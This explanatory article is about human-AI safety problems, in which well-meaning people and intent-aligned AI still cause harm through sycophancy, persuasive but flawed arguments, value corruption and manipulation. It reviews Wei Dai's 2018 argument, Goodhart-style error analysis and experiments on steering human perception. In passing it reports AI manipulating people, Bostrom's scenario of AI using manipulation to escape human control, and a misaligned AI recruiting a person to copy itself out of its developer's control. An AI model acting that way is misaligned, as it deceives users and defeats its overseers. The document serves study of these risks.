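# Human-AI safety problems: how aligned AI and well-meaning people could still produce harm, and how likely that is to matter

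## What a human-AI safety problem is

A human-AI safety problem is a harmful outcome that arises from the interaction of people and AI even though the AI is trying to help the people it serves and those people mean well. The idea belongs to the field of AI safety, which has spent much of its effort on AI with the wrong goals and on people who use AI to do damage.

Suppose a man has paid half of his disabled brother's rent for years. He asks an AI adviser for the strongest argument on whether he has to continue, and the adviser argues fluently that he does not. One step in the argument goes from "nobody could demand this of you" to "you have no reason to do it", which does not follow. Neither the man nor the adviser notices. He stops paying, and his brother loses the flat. The man would have rejected that step if he had had a week to think without anyone prompting him.

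### Alignment, for a machine and for a person

The adviser was aligned throughout, by one widely used definition. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He gave this property the more specific name intent alignment in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research.

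The definition covers an AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an AI buys H apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The AI made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Christiano also allows for moral and psychological errors, so the adviser is an intent-aligned AI that made a moral error. He thought a broader definition that made repairing such errors part of alignment would also be defensible. He preferred the narrow one partly because he judged the problems it leaves out to be much less urgent.

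He concedes two weaknesses. It is unclear what "trying" means for a trained system, since a system need not pursue what its training optimised. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximise it. He considers "what H wants" even more problematic.

The rent case shows why. The man can't be aligned in the sense that the adviser is, because he has no operator whose wishes he is trying to carry out. He is aligned only in the sense that he intends no harm and would like to do right. He may still be confused about what follows from his own principles. He may want to be both a loyal brother and an impartial benefactor and never have ranked the two, or rank them according to whoever spoke to him last. An AI that tries to do what he wants must settle on some version of his wants. If its own advice has shifted them,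 it will serve the shifted wants and still count as intent-aligned. This can lead to value corruption, which is a change in a person's values that the person would reject after careful, uninfluenced reflection.

### Who influences whom

The man and his adviser are an example of the simplest case, in which one AI harms the user it serves. This can happen through a bad argument or through sycophancy, which is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate.

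The problem changes when the AI works for someone other than the person it influences. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of a person who prompts a generative AI to guilt-trip a target into donating to charity. The charity may sincerely believe in its cause, and its AI is loyal to the charity. The donor may have a loyal AI too. Even then, the donor's judgement is safe only if he or his AI can protect it.

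Suppose the adviser from the rent case answers the same question for ten million people. Each conversation shifts one person's views slightly, and those people go on to talk to others, vote and raise children. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, raises the possibility that low-level harm to individuals adds up to large-scale harm to a society. When people reach mistaken views independently, their mistakes differ, so public argument has some chance of exposing them. That chance is smaller if everyone took the same mistake from one source, because fewer people are in a position to object.

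### Where the borders blur

None of these situations needs an AI with aims of its own. Christiano's contrast in the AXRP interview is an AI at cross purposes with humanity, one that wants a great many paperclips while people want to flourish. Nor do they need a villain. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from advanced AI, and they group risks largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent:

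- Misuse: the user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the dealings of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The rent case looks like a mistake and the ten million conversations look like a structural risk, and the plan puts both categories out of scope. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to keep severe harm from mistakes well below the risk from misuse or misalignment. They think structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. Their confidence in testing suits their own example, an AI agent that overloads a power line because it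 does not know that the line needs maintenance, since everyone can see that the line has burned out. The harm is harder to detect when a reader accepts a bad moral argument, because there is no visible damage and the tester may accept the argument too.

Whether a case counts as misalignment depends on how broadly "knowingly" is defined. Shah and colleagues define it broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias that a model has learned, and even a model whose training has led it to believe that some harmful action is good. If the adviser has learned a bias towards conclusions its users will like, the rent case is misalignment by their definition, even though the adviser is intent-aligned by Christiano's.

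The owner's intent is what separates a human-AI safety problem from misuse, since a fraudster could run the charity's fundraising assistant with the same prompts and techniques. Intent alignment doesn't prevent misuse, because an AI that does what its user wants will do so for malicious users too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. Mixed cases are also likely, such as Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control.

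### How judgement fails, and whether it recovers

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, suggested in 2018 that human values may have two weaknesses already familiar from machine learning, which could explain why a decent person's judgement would fail like this.

Distributional shift occurs when a system or a person has to judge situations unlike the ones they learned from. A vision system trained to drive on dry roads does worse in snow. Similarly, someone who learned fairness among a few dozen relatives and neighbours may be unable to judge reliably what is fair to people who will live a thousand years from now.

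An adversarial example is an input found or built to make a system misjudge it. For example, a change too faint for a person to see can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. The human counterpart would be an argument, image or offer that leads someone to agree to something they should refuse. An AI can produce one without malice if it searches through many arguments for the one its user will find most convincing, because that search selects for whatever persuades the user, including errors.

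Two further terms, corrigibility and lock-in, concern whether mistakes can be corrected. A corrigible AI accepts correction and helps its overseers to correct it. If the man writes back that an earlier answer relied on an out-of-date rent figure, a corrigible adviser withdraws the answer and points out what else depended on the figure. This protection depends on the overseer's judgment, and a man who has already accepted the bad argument may correct his adviser in the wrong direction. Lock-in is a state in which a belief, value or institution can no longer practically be revised. For example, a founder can leave a fortune to a trust whose deed forbids any change of purpose, and the trustees will go on funding that purpose after they have all stopped believing in it. The man can start paying rent again, but a society that has written the same mistake into its laws, its schoolbooks and the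 training data of its next AI advisers may find it much harder to reverse.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in this literature, is any communication that changes what someone believes, values or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. A doctor can persuade a patient without manipulating her by showing her the trial results, but inventing a waiting list so that she signs today would be manipulation.

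Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by whether the influence respects the target's reasoning. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if these survive the target's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and keep coercion (forcibly restricting someone's options) and nudging (rearranging how the options appear) separate from it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as influence that often conceals its purpose or plays on emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, say the distinction is hard to sustain in practice because many conversations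 contain both. For example, a fitness coach can cite the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client.

Philosophers also disagree about how to define manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not conscious of it and could not easily become so. Faden, Beauchamp and King treat it as pressure that is stronger than rational persuasion but weaker than coercion. Their example is a physician who makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug.

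Under the pressure definition, a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is manipulating the parent. Under the hidden-influence definition, the teenager is not, because the nagging is open. This difference has practical consequences for AI companions. If a companion pleaded with its user forty times a day not to log off, a developer who screened only for hidden influence would pass it as safe.

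Hidden influence is also hard to establish for AI. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) considers asking people whether they are aware of what a system is doing, and notes that many AI systems may already count as covert because people understand so little of how they work. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* finds that an alternative test, whether influence "bypasses reason", is both too broad and too narrow. For instance, it would wrongly count testimony as manipulation, because people take one another's word for things without conscious reasoning.

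The theory relevant to the rent case is that manipulation is trickery. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails. In Claudia Mills's version, the manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. The adviser did not know its reasons were bad, so by this definition it did not manipulate anyone. Other philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ask only whether the reason is in fact bad, and by that standard the adviser's argument may well count as manipulation.

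Klenk himself proposes that manipulators are negligent, because they influence people by some method without caring whether it reveals good reasons to them. If the adviser chose its argument for its power to convince and didn't check whether it was sound, it manipulated the man while trying to help him. This may be the most useful of the accounts for AI, because developers can examine how a system selects its words more easily than they can determine what it knows, although "without caring" still describes a state of mind. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation has a sharp boundary and treats it as a cluster of features that come in degrees.

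### How to read a persuasion effect

Researchers can measure whether people change their opinions without first settling what to call the change. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three randomised experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned either to talk to a language model instructed to argue for a set position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. After the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, participants rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the mean final rating in the treated group minus that in the control group. Because assignment was random, the groups should differ systematically only in the conversation, and anything else that shifts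 opinion that day affects both groups.

If the control group averages 50 and the treated group averages 55, the effect is 5 percentage points, but that does not mean 5% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 5 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 50 while the others did not move. A 5-point move takes someone who starts at 48 from disagreement to agreement, but someone who starts at 30 still disagrees. An election depends on how many people change sides, which cannot be determined from the average.

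Detecting a 5-point effect requires a large enough sample. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 (an assumed but plausible figure), the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups of n people is about 1.96 × 25 × √(2/n). With 100 people in each group, the margin is roughly 7 points, so a study could easily miss a true effect of 5. With 2,500 in each, it is about 1.4 points. Adjusting for people's first ratings, as Hackenburg and colleagues do, narrows the margin further.

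In politics, 5 points is a large shift. In a December 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts that at roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

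The average effect of the same conversations can differ a lot, though, depending on which participants the researchers count. Hackenburg and colleagues report an average of 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 among those who disagreed at the start. Including people who already agree lowers the average. In the *Nature* study, a bot that supported a participant's own view had little effect, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

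The comparison group matters just as much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than a written message from the same model. That implies effects of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation, so a researcher testing the conversation would report an effect of about 3 points if the control group read the message, and about 10 if it received no persuasion. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that themselves favoured one side. A 5-point effect over those cards would be harder to achieve than a 5-point effect over no persuasion.

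The effects also fade. A month later, 36% to 42% of the GPT-4o effect remained, and at that rate a 5-point effect would shrink to about 2 points. The effects may not carry over to ordinary life either. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain a long, fact-heavy political conversation with a machine outside a survey.

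Good evidence also changes people's views, so a persuasion effect does not measure manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count a model's manipulative cues separately from the change in people's views, and they found that the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the change. Value corruption is even harder to measure. A control group gives an estimate of what similar people think without the conversation, but to show that the adviser's argument made the man's values worse, an experimenter would need to know what he himself would have concluded after that quiet week.

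## The argument made in 2018

Two works from 2014 anticipated parts of the argument. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered which abilities an AI would need to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, lists six of these "superpowers". One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control, win support and steer people's decisions. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with strong research skills could develop social skills it didn't start with. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) takes Bostrom to suggest that such systems would probably develop unforeseen skill at manipulating human psychology. In Bostrom's scenario, though, the AI manipulates people to gain power.

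Stuart Armstrong, who also studied the risks of advanced AI, argued that the danger can arise without a hostile AI. He first imagined an evil AI that designs possible futures and shows them to human inspectors, who decide which to bring about. The AI would design a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides enormous suffering at a level of detail no inspector reaches. If such a world is possible, anyone who searches all possible futures for the most attractive one may find it, even if no AI planned it. Armstrong also worried about "marketing worlds", which hide nothing on purpose but score highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. A truly good world would score lower because its inhabitants wouldn't devote themselves to looking happy.

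He proposed searching through fewer possible futures. People could accept any future that looks good enough, or choose only among the results of a few important decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures, and he thought a set that small probably wouldn't include a marketing world.

### Harm that nobody intends

Wei Dai set out his argument in two short forum posts in December 2018. Its first premise is that human values, like machine-learning systems, may fail under distributional shift and on adversarial examples. He suspected that people's judgements make sense only in a small region of possible situations and are close to random outside it. The second premise is that an AI trying to help people will take them out of that region unless its designers prevent this. He described four ways an AI could do so.

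An AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in situations so new, that their moral development can't keep up. Dai later gave the example of someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that creatures that seem to be sentient have accidentally evolved in the game. The player has to decide whether he may shut it down, and whether it matters if he saves it first but never means to run it again, or if identical creatures live on in another copy. Human instincts about killing come from a world in which nobody could be saved and restored. Leaving the game running isn't necessarily the safe choice, because if shutting it down is fine, he may be wasting resources that could do more good elsewhere.

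An AI could also create options that some part of a person's motivation can't resist, such as much stronger versions of today's video games and social media. The person's considered view may be sound, and they may still give in to a craving. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, discussed the posts with Dai and imagined a society in which everyone constantly takes a pleasant drug that has no side effects. He thought it unlikely that anyone there would check whether this was what they had wanted.

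The other two routes can begin with a request for help. Suppose a retired teacher asks an AI how she should spend the next twenty years. The AI drafts many plans, predicts how highly she would rate each one, and shows her the plan with the highest predicted rating. That plan may be the best one for her, or it may be the one she most overrates. In trying to find out what she wants, the AI has in effect searched for errors in her judgement. In the other route, someone may ask for arguments, like the man who wanted to know whether he had to keep paying his brother's rent, and receive one that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

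Dai granted that people would invent new addictions and disruptive technologies even without AI, but he claimed that AI would, by default, speed up their invention more than it sped up the understanding people need to handle them. His argument depends heavily on this premise, because if AI sped up moral understanding just as much, people might meet each new situation about as well prepared as they are now.

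His reason for it borrows from the theory of computation. Computer scientists sort problems into levels called the polynomial hierarchy. The lowest levels contain problems that a computer can solve quickly and problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, such as fitting a school's lessons into a timetable. A problem higher up would be to find a timetable that still works whatever combination of teachers is away. Checking even one such timetable means going through a vast number of combinations of absences.

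Dai suspected that several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up progress on problems like those at the low levels of the hierarchy. Philosophical problems might belong at a high level or outside the hierarchy, or people might not know how to pose them in a form that anyone can check. A moral principle looks more like the harder timetable, because it has to survive every case someone might bring against it. But this is an analogy, and Dai offered no proof that ethics belongs at any particular level.

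He was comparing aligned AI with no AI at all. Relative to no AI, aligned AI could speed up the wrong kind of progress and still be better than having only misaligned AI. In his toy example, a world without nuclear weapons acquires an AI that does what its users want. The AI is very good at weapons design but only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody built the bomb, but if several nations had the AI, it would still get built sooner.

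Dai concluded that AI designers have a duty to ask whether their design makes human weaknesses worse than another design would. They shouldn't assume that people are safe and then try to show that an AI stays safe when such people train it or work with it. He also saw an opportunity for designers to build AI that supports moral reflection, or even to transfer power from people, who are probably unsafe, to AIs built from the start to be safe.

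### What a long search does to a person's mistakes

In a rough calculation for the retired teacher's case, each plan has a true value, which is what she would think of it after long and careful reflection, and a judged value, which is the true value plus an error. Suppose true values and errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI picks the plan with the highest judged value.

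If M is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the plan judged best of N has an average judged value of √2 × M. On average, half of this is true value and half is error, because the two have the same spread. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for M, which yields about 1.54 for ten draws and 4.87 for a million. The average true value and average error are therefore each about 1.1 for the plan judged best of ten, and about 3.4 for the plan judged best of a million.

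The teacher therefore overrates the winner of the long search by 3.4 points. That is a serious mistake, but she is still much better off than with the best of ten. Each further gain does take many more plans. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on how AI systems select among their own answers, uses the classical result that M grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N), so a hundred thousand times as many plans brings her roughly three times the value. But a hard enough search doesn't make every error in judgement harmful, so the simplest version of the worry is false, and Dai's argument works only for errors of a particular kind.

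Heavy-tailed errors would be enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Book sales have a heavy tail, since a few titles sell thousands of times as many copies as the typical book, while adult height has a light one, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. If the teacher's errors follow the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, the largest of a million errors is typically in the hundreds. The best true value among the million plans is only about 4.9, so the errors almost entirely determine which plan wins.

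Errors that grow with novelty can also cause this problem, even if every error follows a bell curve. Suppose one plan in a hundred is so strange that the teacher's error about it has five times the usual spread. A set of ten plans will usually contain no strange ones. A million plans contain about 10,000. The highest-rated of these scores nearly 20, of which only a twenty-sixth is true value, and so beats the highest-rated familiar plan, which scores about 7.

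| The teacher's errors | True value of the best-judged of 10 plans | True value of the best-judged of 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, the same for every plan | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, two degrees of freedom) | 0.7 | under 0.01 |
| Normal, but five times wider for one strange plan in 100 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

With either of the last two kinds of error, the longer search leaves her worse off than the shorter one, even though its plan looks far better to her.

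*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the results for independent errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper's model, an agent accepts any option whose judged value exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options if the errors are heavy-tailed and true value has a much lighter tail. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. This happens because a very high judged value most likely comes from moderately high true value and error when both tails are light, but from a single enormous error when errors have a heavy tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post on the same model, advises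 against optimising too hard if the error is heavy-tailed and recommends going "full speed ahead" if it is light-tailed.

This also limits Armstrong's remedy, which is to accept any future that looks good enough. The agent in the theorem does the same, so if inspectors make heavy-tailed errors, the remedy protects them only while their threshold for "good enough" stays low.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real systems probably violate it. They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero, but the judge makes them only about mediocre options, whose true value is within 1 point of the average. A long search then picks a mediocre option that the judge wildly overrates instead of an excellent one that the judge rates correctly. They say the winner's true value tends to 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because options at the top of the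 mediocre range need slightly less overrating to win, but either way, searching longer eventually stops improving the result.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) is more reassuring about light tails. It finds that if both the goal and the error have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. But the mediocre-options example shows that light tails alone don't guarantee that true value keeps rising. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found a similar failure in AI systems that generate many answers and keep the one rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers). Even when the scores follow bell curves, drawing more answers can make the final choice worse if the scores of wrong answers vary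 widely, which is close to the case of the strange plans.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where too much optimisation of a measure does nothing for the true goal, from a strong one, where it does damage. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which applies. In the model of Kwa and colleagues, with independent heavy-tailed errors, true value only returns to the average. Even so, an average plan could be a real loss for the teacher, because her present life is the result of decades of choices and is probably much better than a plan drawn at random.

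The remaining question is what kind of errors real judges make. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, including those the larger model gave to 16,000 passages written by a chatbot, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found only small gains. These results suggest light tails. But a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that optimising hard against small reward models makes the results worse, and Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and true value explains the difference. If human judgement resembles these models, the danger lies less in rare, gigantic errors than in regions where people judge badly, as Dai had proposed. Reward models are a poor stand-in for people, however, so experimenters have had to test human judgement directly.

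### Harm on someone else's behalf

The second problem Dai described arises when many AIs serve different owners, or nobody. Each owner has an incentive to use his AI to shift other people's values in his favour, even if they lose more than he gains.

Dai thought that attack would be easier than defence because success at manipulation is easy to measure. A charity's fundraising AI can count the donations each message brings in, keep the messages that work and try variations on them. The donor's AI has no such score, because it would have to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and philosophers haven't agreed on where that boundary lies. It could cut off all the donor's outside contact, even with friends, who may be repeating what someone else's AI told them, but he would then lose the conversations through which people improve their values.

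This claim is most convincing for single acts such as a gift or a vote. A lasting change in someone's values is harder to measure, since the manipulator has to wait to see whether it holds, and the effects in persuasion experiments shrink considerably within a month. The donor can also partly protect himself without a perfect detector, for instance by waiting a week before any large gift, though that wouldn't help much against an AI that influences him a little every day for years.

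Dai also argued that people with simple and certain values have an advantage over people with complex and uncertain ones. In one of his examples, a man wants only to maximise the glory of his god and sees no need for further moral development, so he can tell his AI to block any message that might change his values. Someone who is unsure what she values can't do the same, because she needs some of those messages to find out. Dai expected the man to be better at manipulating others too, but explained only why he would be better at resisting manipulation. A filter that strict would also block news the man needs to pursue his goal. Still, if Dai is right, the values that survive attempts at manipulation will tend to be those whose holders never doubted them.

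Shah asked why the corruption of values deserved special attention. Competing superintelligent AIs could do harm in many ways even if each one was aligned, for instance through an arms race, and he thought it more important to prevent that competition. Dai replied that AIs might solve the general problem by becoming very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging in a way that each side could verify. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect the balance of power beforehand. If the holders of simple values had become more powerful by then, a peaceful settlement would lock in their advantage.

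### Objections and replies

One reader denied that a person's values could be open to adversarial examples. An image classifier that labels a dog as a toaster is wrong about what the photograph shows, the reader argued, but a person's values cannot be wrong in this way because they are themselves the standard. The reader also expected to be indifferent between two truly alien situations rather than rank them at random, and thought that anything that changed this indifference would be new knowledge, not new values.

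Dai admitted that he had no formal account of this, but answered that people already regard some values as more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood, or can support with deep reasons, seems less arbitrary than one they hold because a cosmic ray struck their brain. Dai thought a random verdict on an unfamiliar situation was more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. He partly accepted the point about indifference. He suggested that people apply their values to a mental model of a situation, and if the situation is too alien, they can't form a model and so can't judge it. But he added that the process of building the model can also go wrong. His example was ineffective charities, many of which may in effect exploit errors in how people estimate the good their donations do.

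A person's own reflection also provides a standard. The man who stopped paying his brother's rent would reject the bad argument himself after a quiet week, so we can say he went wrong without appealing to an outside fact. This answer requires his reflection to have a reasonably stable result. If he would reach opposite conclusions depending on which book he read first, it is unclear which conclusion would count as corruption, and the objection regains much of its force.

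Another reader argued that the problem is hopeless if people can never recognise the situations in which their values misfire, and that otherwise their complete values are immune, as is any AI that models those values accurately. But people can recognise a mistake too late. The man could act on the argument today and see through it in a week, so an accurate model of him would have to predict what he would think next week and give that more weight than what he is saying now.

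Shah's main objection was that people can reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, so they should often be able to detect an adversarial example. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be horribly wrong outside familiar environments, but he didn't think the same was obviously true of careful reasoning. Dai agreed that reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements if people had enough time and friendly company. But he thought it often goes wrong in the short or medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would reach them even in the end. He regarded extremely persuasive but wrong arguments as adversarial examples for reasoning itself.

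In another exchange, one reader considered reflection the dangerous part of the mind and instinct the safeguard, as when a grand theory of society recommends killing a whole class of people and the thinker instinctively refuses. Dai replied that instincts come from a narrow range of experience and give little guidance about cases like the sentient creatures in the game. He came to think of intuition and reasoning as checks on each other, because people feel confused when the two disagree. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or if someone is so confident in one that it overrides the other. He thought the check might be good enough against most human persuaders, though he suggested that people had already beaten it in cases like Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults. He doubted that it would hold against a much more powerful optimiser.

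Shah replied that human reasoning has worked far outside the environment in which people evolved, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from. This is a good reason to doubt that human judgement is as brittle as the classifiers of 2018. He also mentioned, against his own position, that an adversarial image that fools one deep-learning model often fools others with a different design, so combining several of them mostly doesn't help. If intuition and reasoning share enough weaknesses, having both may help less than it seems to.

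Another objection was that a superintelligent AI would foresee the problem, since Dai had, and that if it shared its user's values and the user thought it wrong to corrupt people's values, it would try hard not to. Dai's first answer was that many users don't share his concern, and under some approaches to alignment, their AIs would be only as careful as they are.

His second answer applies to careful users too. An AI will face choices it can't settle from what it already knows about its user's values. It could ask her, but it may not know how to describe an unfamiliar choice without pushing her towards an answer. If it is very cautious, it may do nothing, or take only options that seem safe and give up much of the benefit. With too little caution, it may corrupt her values while trying hard not to. Foresight helps but doesn't settle what a neutral question would be. An AI could still avoid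 the cruder mistakes, for example by not showing the teacher whichever of a million plans it expects her to find most attractive.

Paul Christiano accepted most of the argument but asked what the comparison with machine learning added, since people were already known to behave badly in response to some inputs, and the available remedies differ from those for a flawed image classifier. Dai said the comparison had changed his estimate of how widespread the problem is. He had thought human errors were like software bugs, which appear in rare edge cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of inputs, and badly outside it. The comparison can suggest this possibility but can't show how large the region is, and Shah's point about human reasoning is a reason to think it is larger than Dai thought.

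They also disagreed about corrigibility. Dai thought it was in some ways opposed to safety, because an AI that accepts correction from a misled person will take on that person's mistakes. Christiano replied that this shows only that people in ordinary circumstances may be the wrong ones to correct an AI, and that it could defer to an idealised version of them instead.

Christiano described the remaining disagreement as a mild, quantitative one about how important various problems were and how much further work on each would achieve. He planned to keep working on intent alignment, partly because he had built up an understanding of it that would be hard to pass on. He agreed that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. Shah added that researchers who try to improve safety in step with AI's abilities can leave this problem for later. Dai thought they should at least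 acknowledge that it exists and that someone will have to solve it. Christiano expected AI systems to do most of the work on it in the long run, but warned that a lot of damage could happen before they were able to.

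## Tests of whether people can be steered by unusual inputs, 2018 to 2026

Wei Dai and Shah disagreed about how far people can trust their own judgement in unfamiliar conditions, and neither had an experiment that could settle it. Dai later asked for empirical evidence of how serious the problem is. By then, researchers had begun to test the comparison between people and machine learning systems, starting with eyesight, and they have since tested it on simple choices and moral judgements.

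### Altered photographs

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs until ten image-recognition networks misidentified them, for example mistaking cats for dogs. No pixel changed by more than 32 of 255 brightness levels, so people could notice the change but still recognise the cats. Each image appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and 38 people had to say which of two things they had seen.

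In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on altered photographs than on clean ones. To test whether the alteration had simply spoiled the picture, the researchers also added the pattern of changes upside down, which distorted the photograph just as much but hardly affected the networks. Of the 35 people, 22 did worse with the pattern the right way up than upside down. In some trials neither answer was correct. For instance, people might have to call an aeroplane altered towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the answer targeted by the alteration more often than chance would predict.

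Viewers with no time limit generally weren't fooled, possibly because the brain's many feedback connections had time to correct the error. Elsayed and colleagues also suggest that people with plenty of time may still be vulnerable, but to alterations that researchers can't find using networks without such feedback.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, let people look at pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they liked. People misjudged 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the controls, though this may be partly because the alterations hid useful details. In another experiment, also without a time limit, 389 people compared two slightly different versions of the same photograph and said, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. They picked the version that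 neural networks had altered towards "cat" 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the smallest alteration, of two brightness levels, they picked it 52% of the time. A neural network not used to design the images picked it 85.3% of the time.

Extra time therefore doesn't remove the effect completely. But the participants weren't mistaking an omelette for a cat. They had almost no other reason to prefer either picture, so a very weak influence could sway their choice.

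Images designed on a neural network to steer people will work only if the network fails in the same ways people do. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people can often guess how a machine will label an adversarial image, which suggests some overlap. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once they controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the answer options.

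*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found that image alterations that fool a neural network can also fool people, but that this depends heavily on the network. Alterations designed on an ordinary network barely affected people. Alterations that fooled networks trained on adversarial examples to resist small changes also fooled people. Viewers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose among nine kinds of animal. With these alterations, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the researchers tried to steer viewers to a particular animal, viewers chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

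These alterations were less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, and random noise of the same size doesn't impair human recognition. Steering succeeded 70% of the time when the starting picture was pure noise, and 55% of the time even when it was an ordinary picture from the internet or social media.

This weakens Shah's contrast between human reasoning and classifiers that fail on pictures very close to familiar ones. A small change to an ordinary photograph can also change what people see in it, if whoever makes the change has a good enough model of human vision to find the right one. It is less clear that the viewers made a mistake. If a network redraws a dog's ears and muzzle so well that everyone sees a cat, "cat" may be a fair description of the new picture. We also don't know whether someone with a full minute to look would still recognise the dog.

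### Rewards arranged to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan applied a similar method to decisions in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). In their simplest task, a person repeatedly chooses between a left and a right square. If the chosen square carries a reward, a smiling face appears and the person earns one cent. Before each choice, a program called the adversary sets which squares carry a reward. It is designed to make the person prefer one square, say the left, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task.

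The researchers built and tested the adversary in three steps:

1. They trained a small neural network with a memory to imitate human players, using the choices of 484 people in an ordinary version of the task. In each round the network received the previous choice and its result, then predicted the next choice. Training raised the probability that it gave to what the person had actually done.
2. They froze this imitation player and let the adversary practise on it. The adversary could read the imitation player's internal state, and it scored a point whenever the imitation player chose the left square. It learned by trial and error which rewards produced the most points. Real people could not have supplied enough practice.
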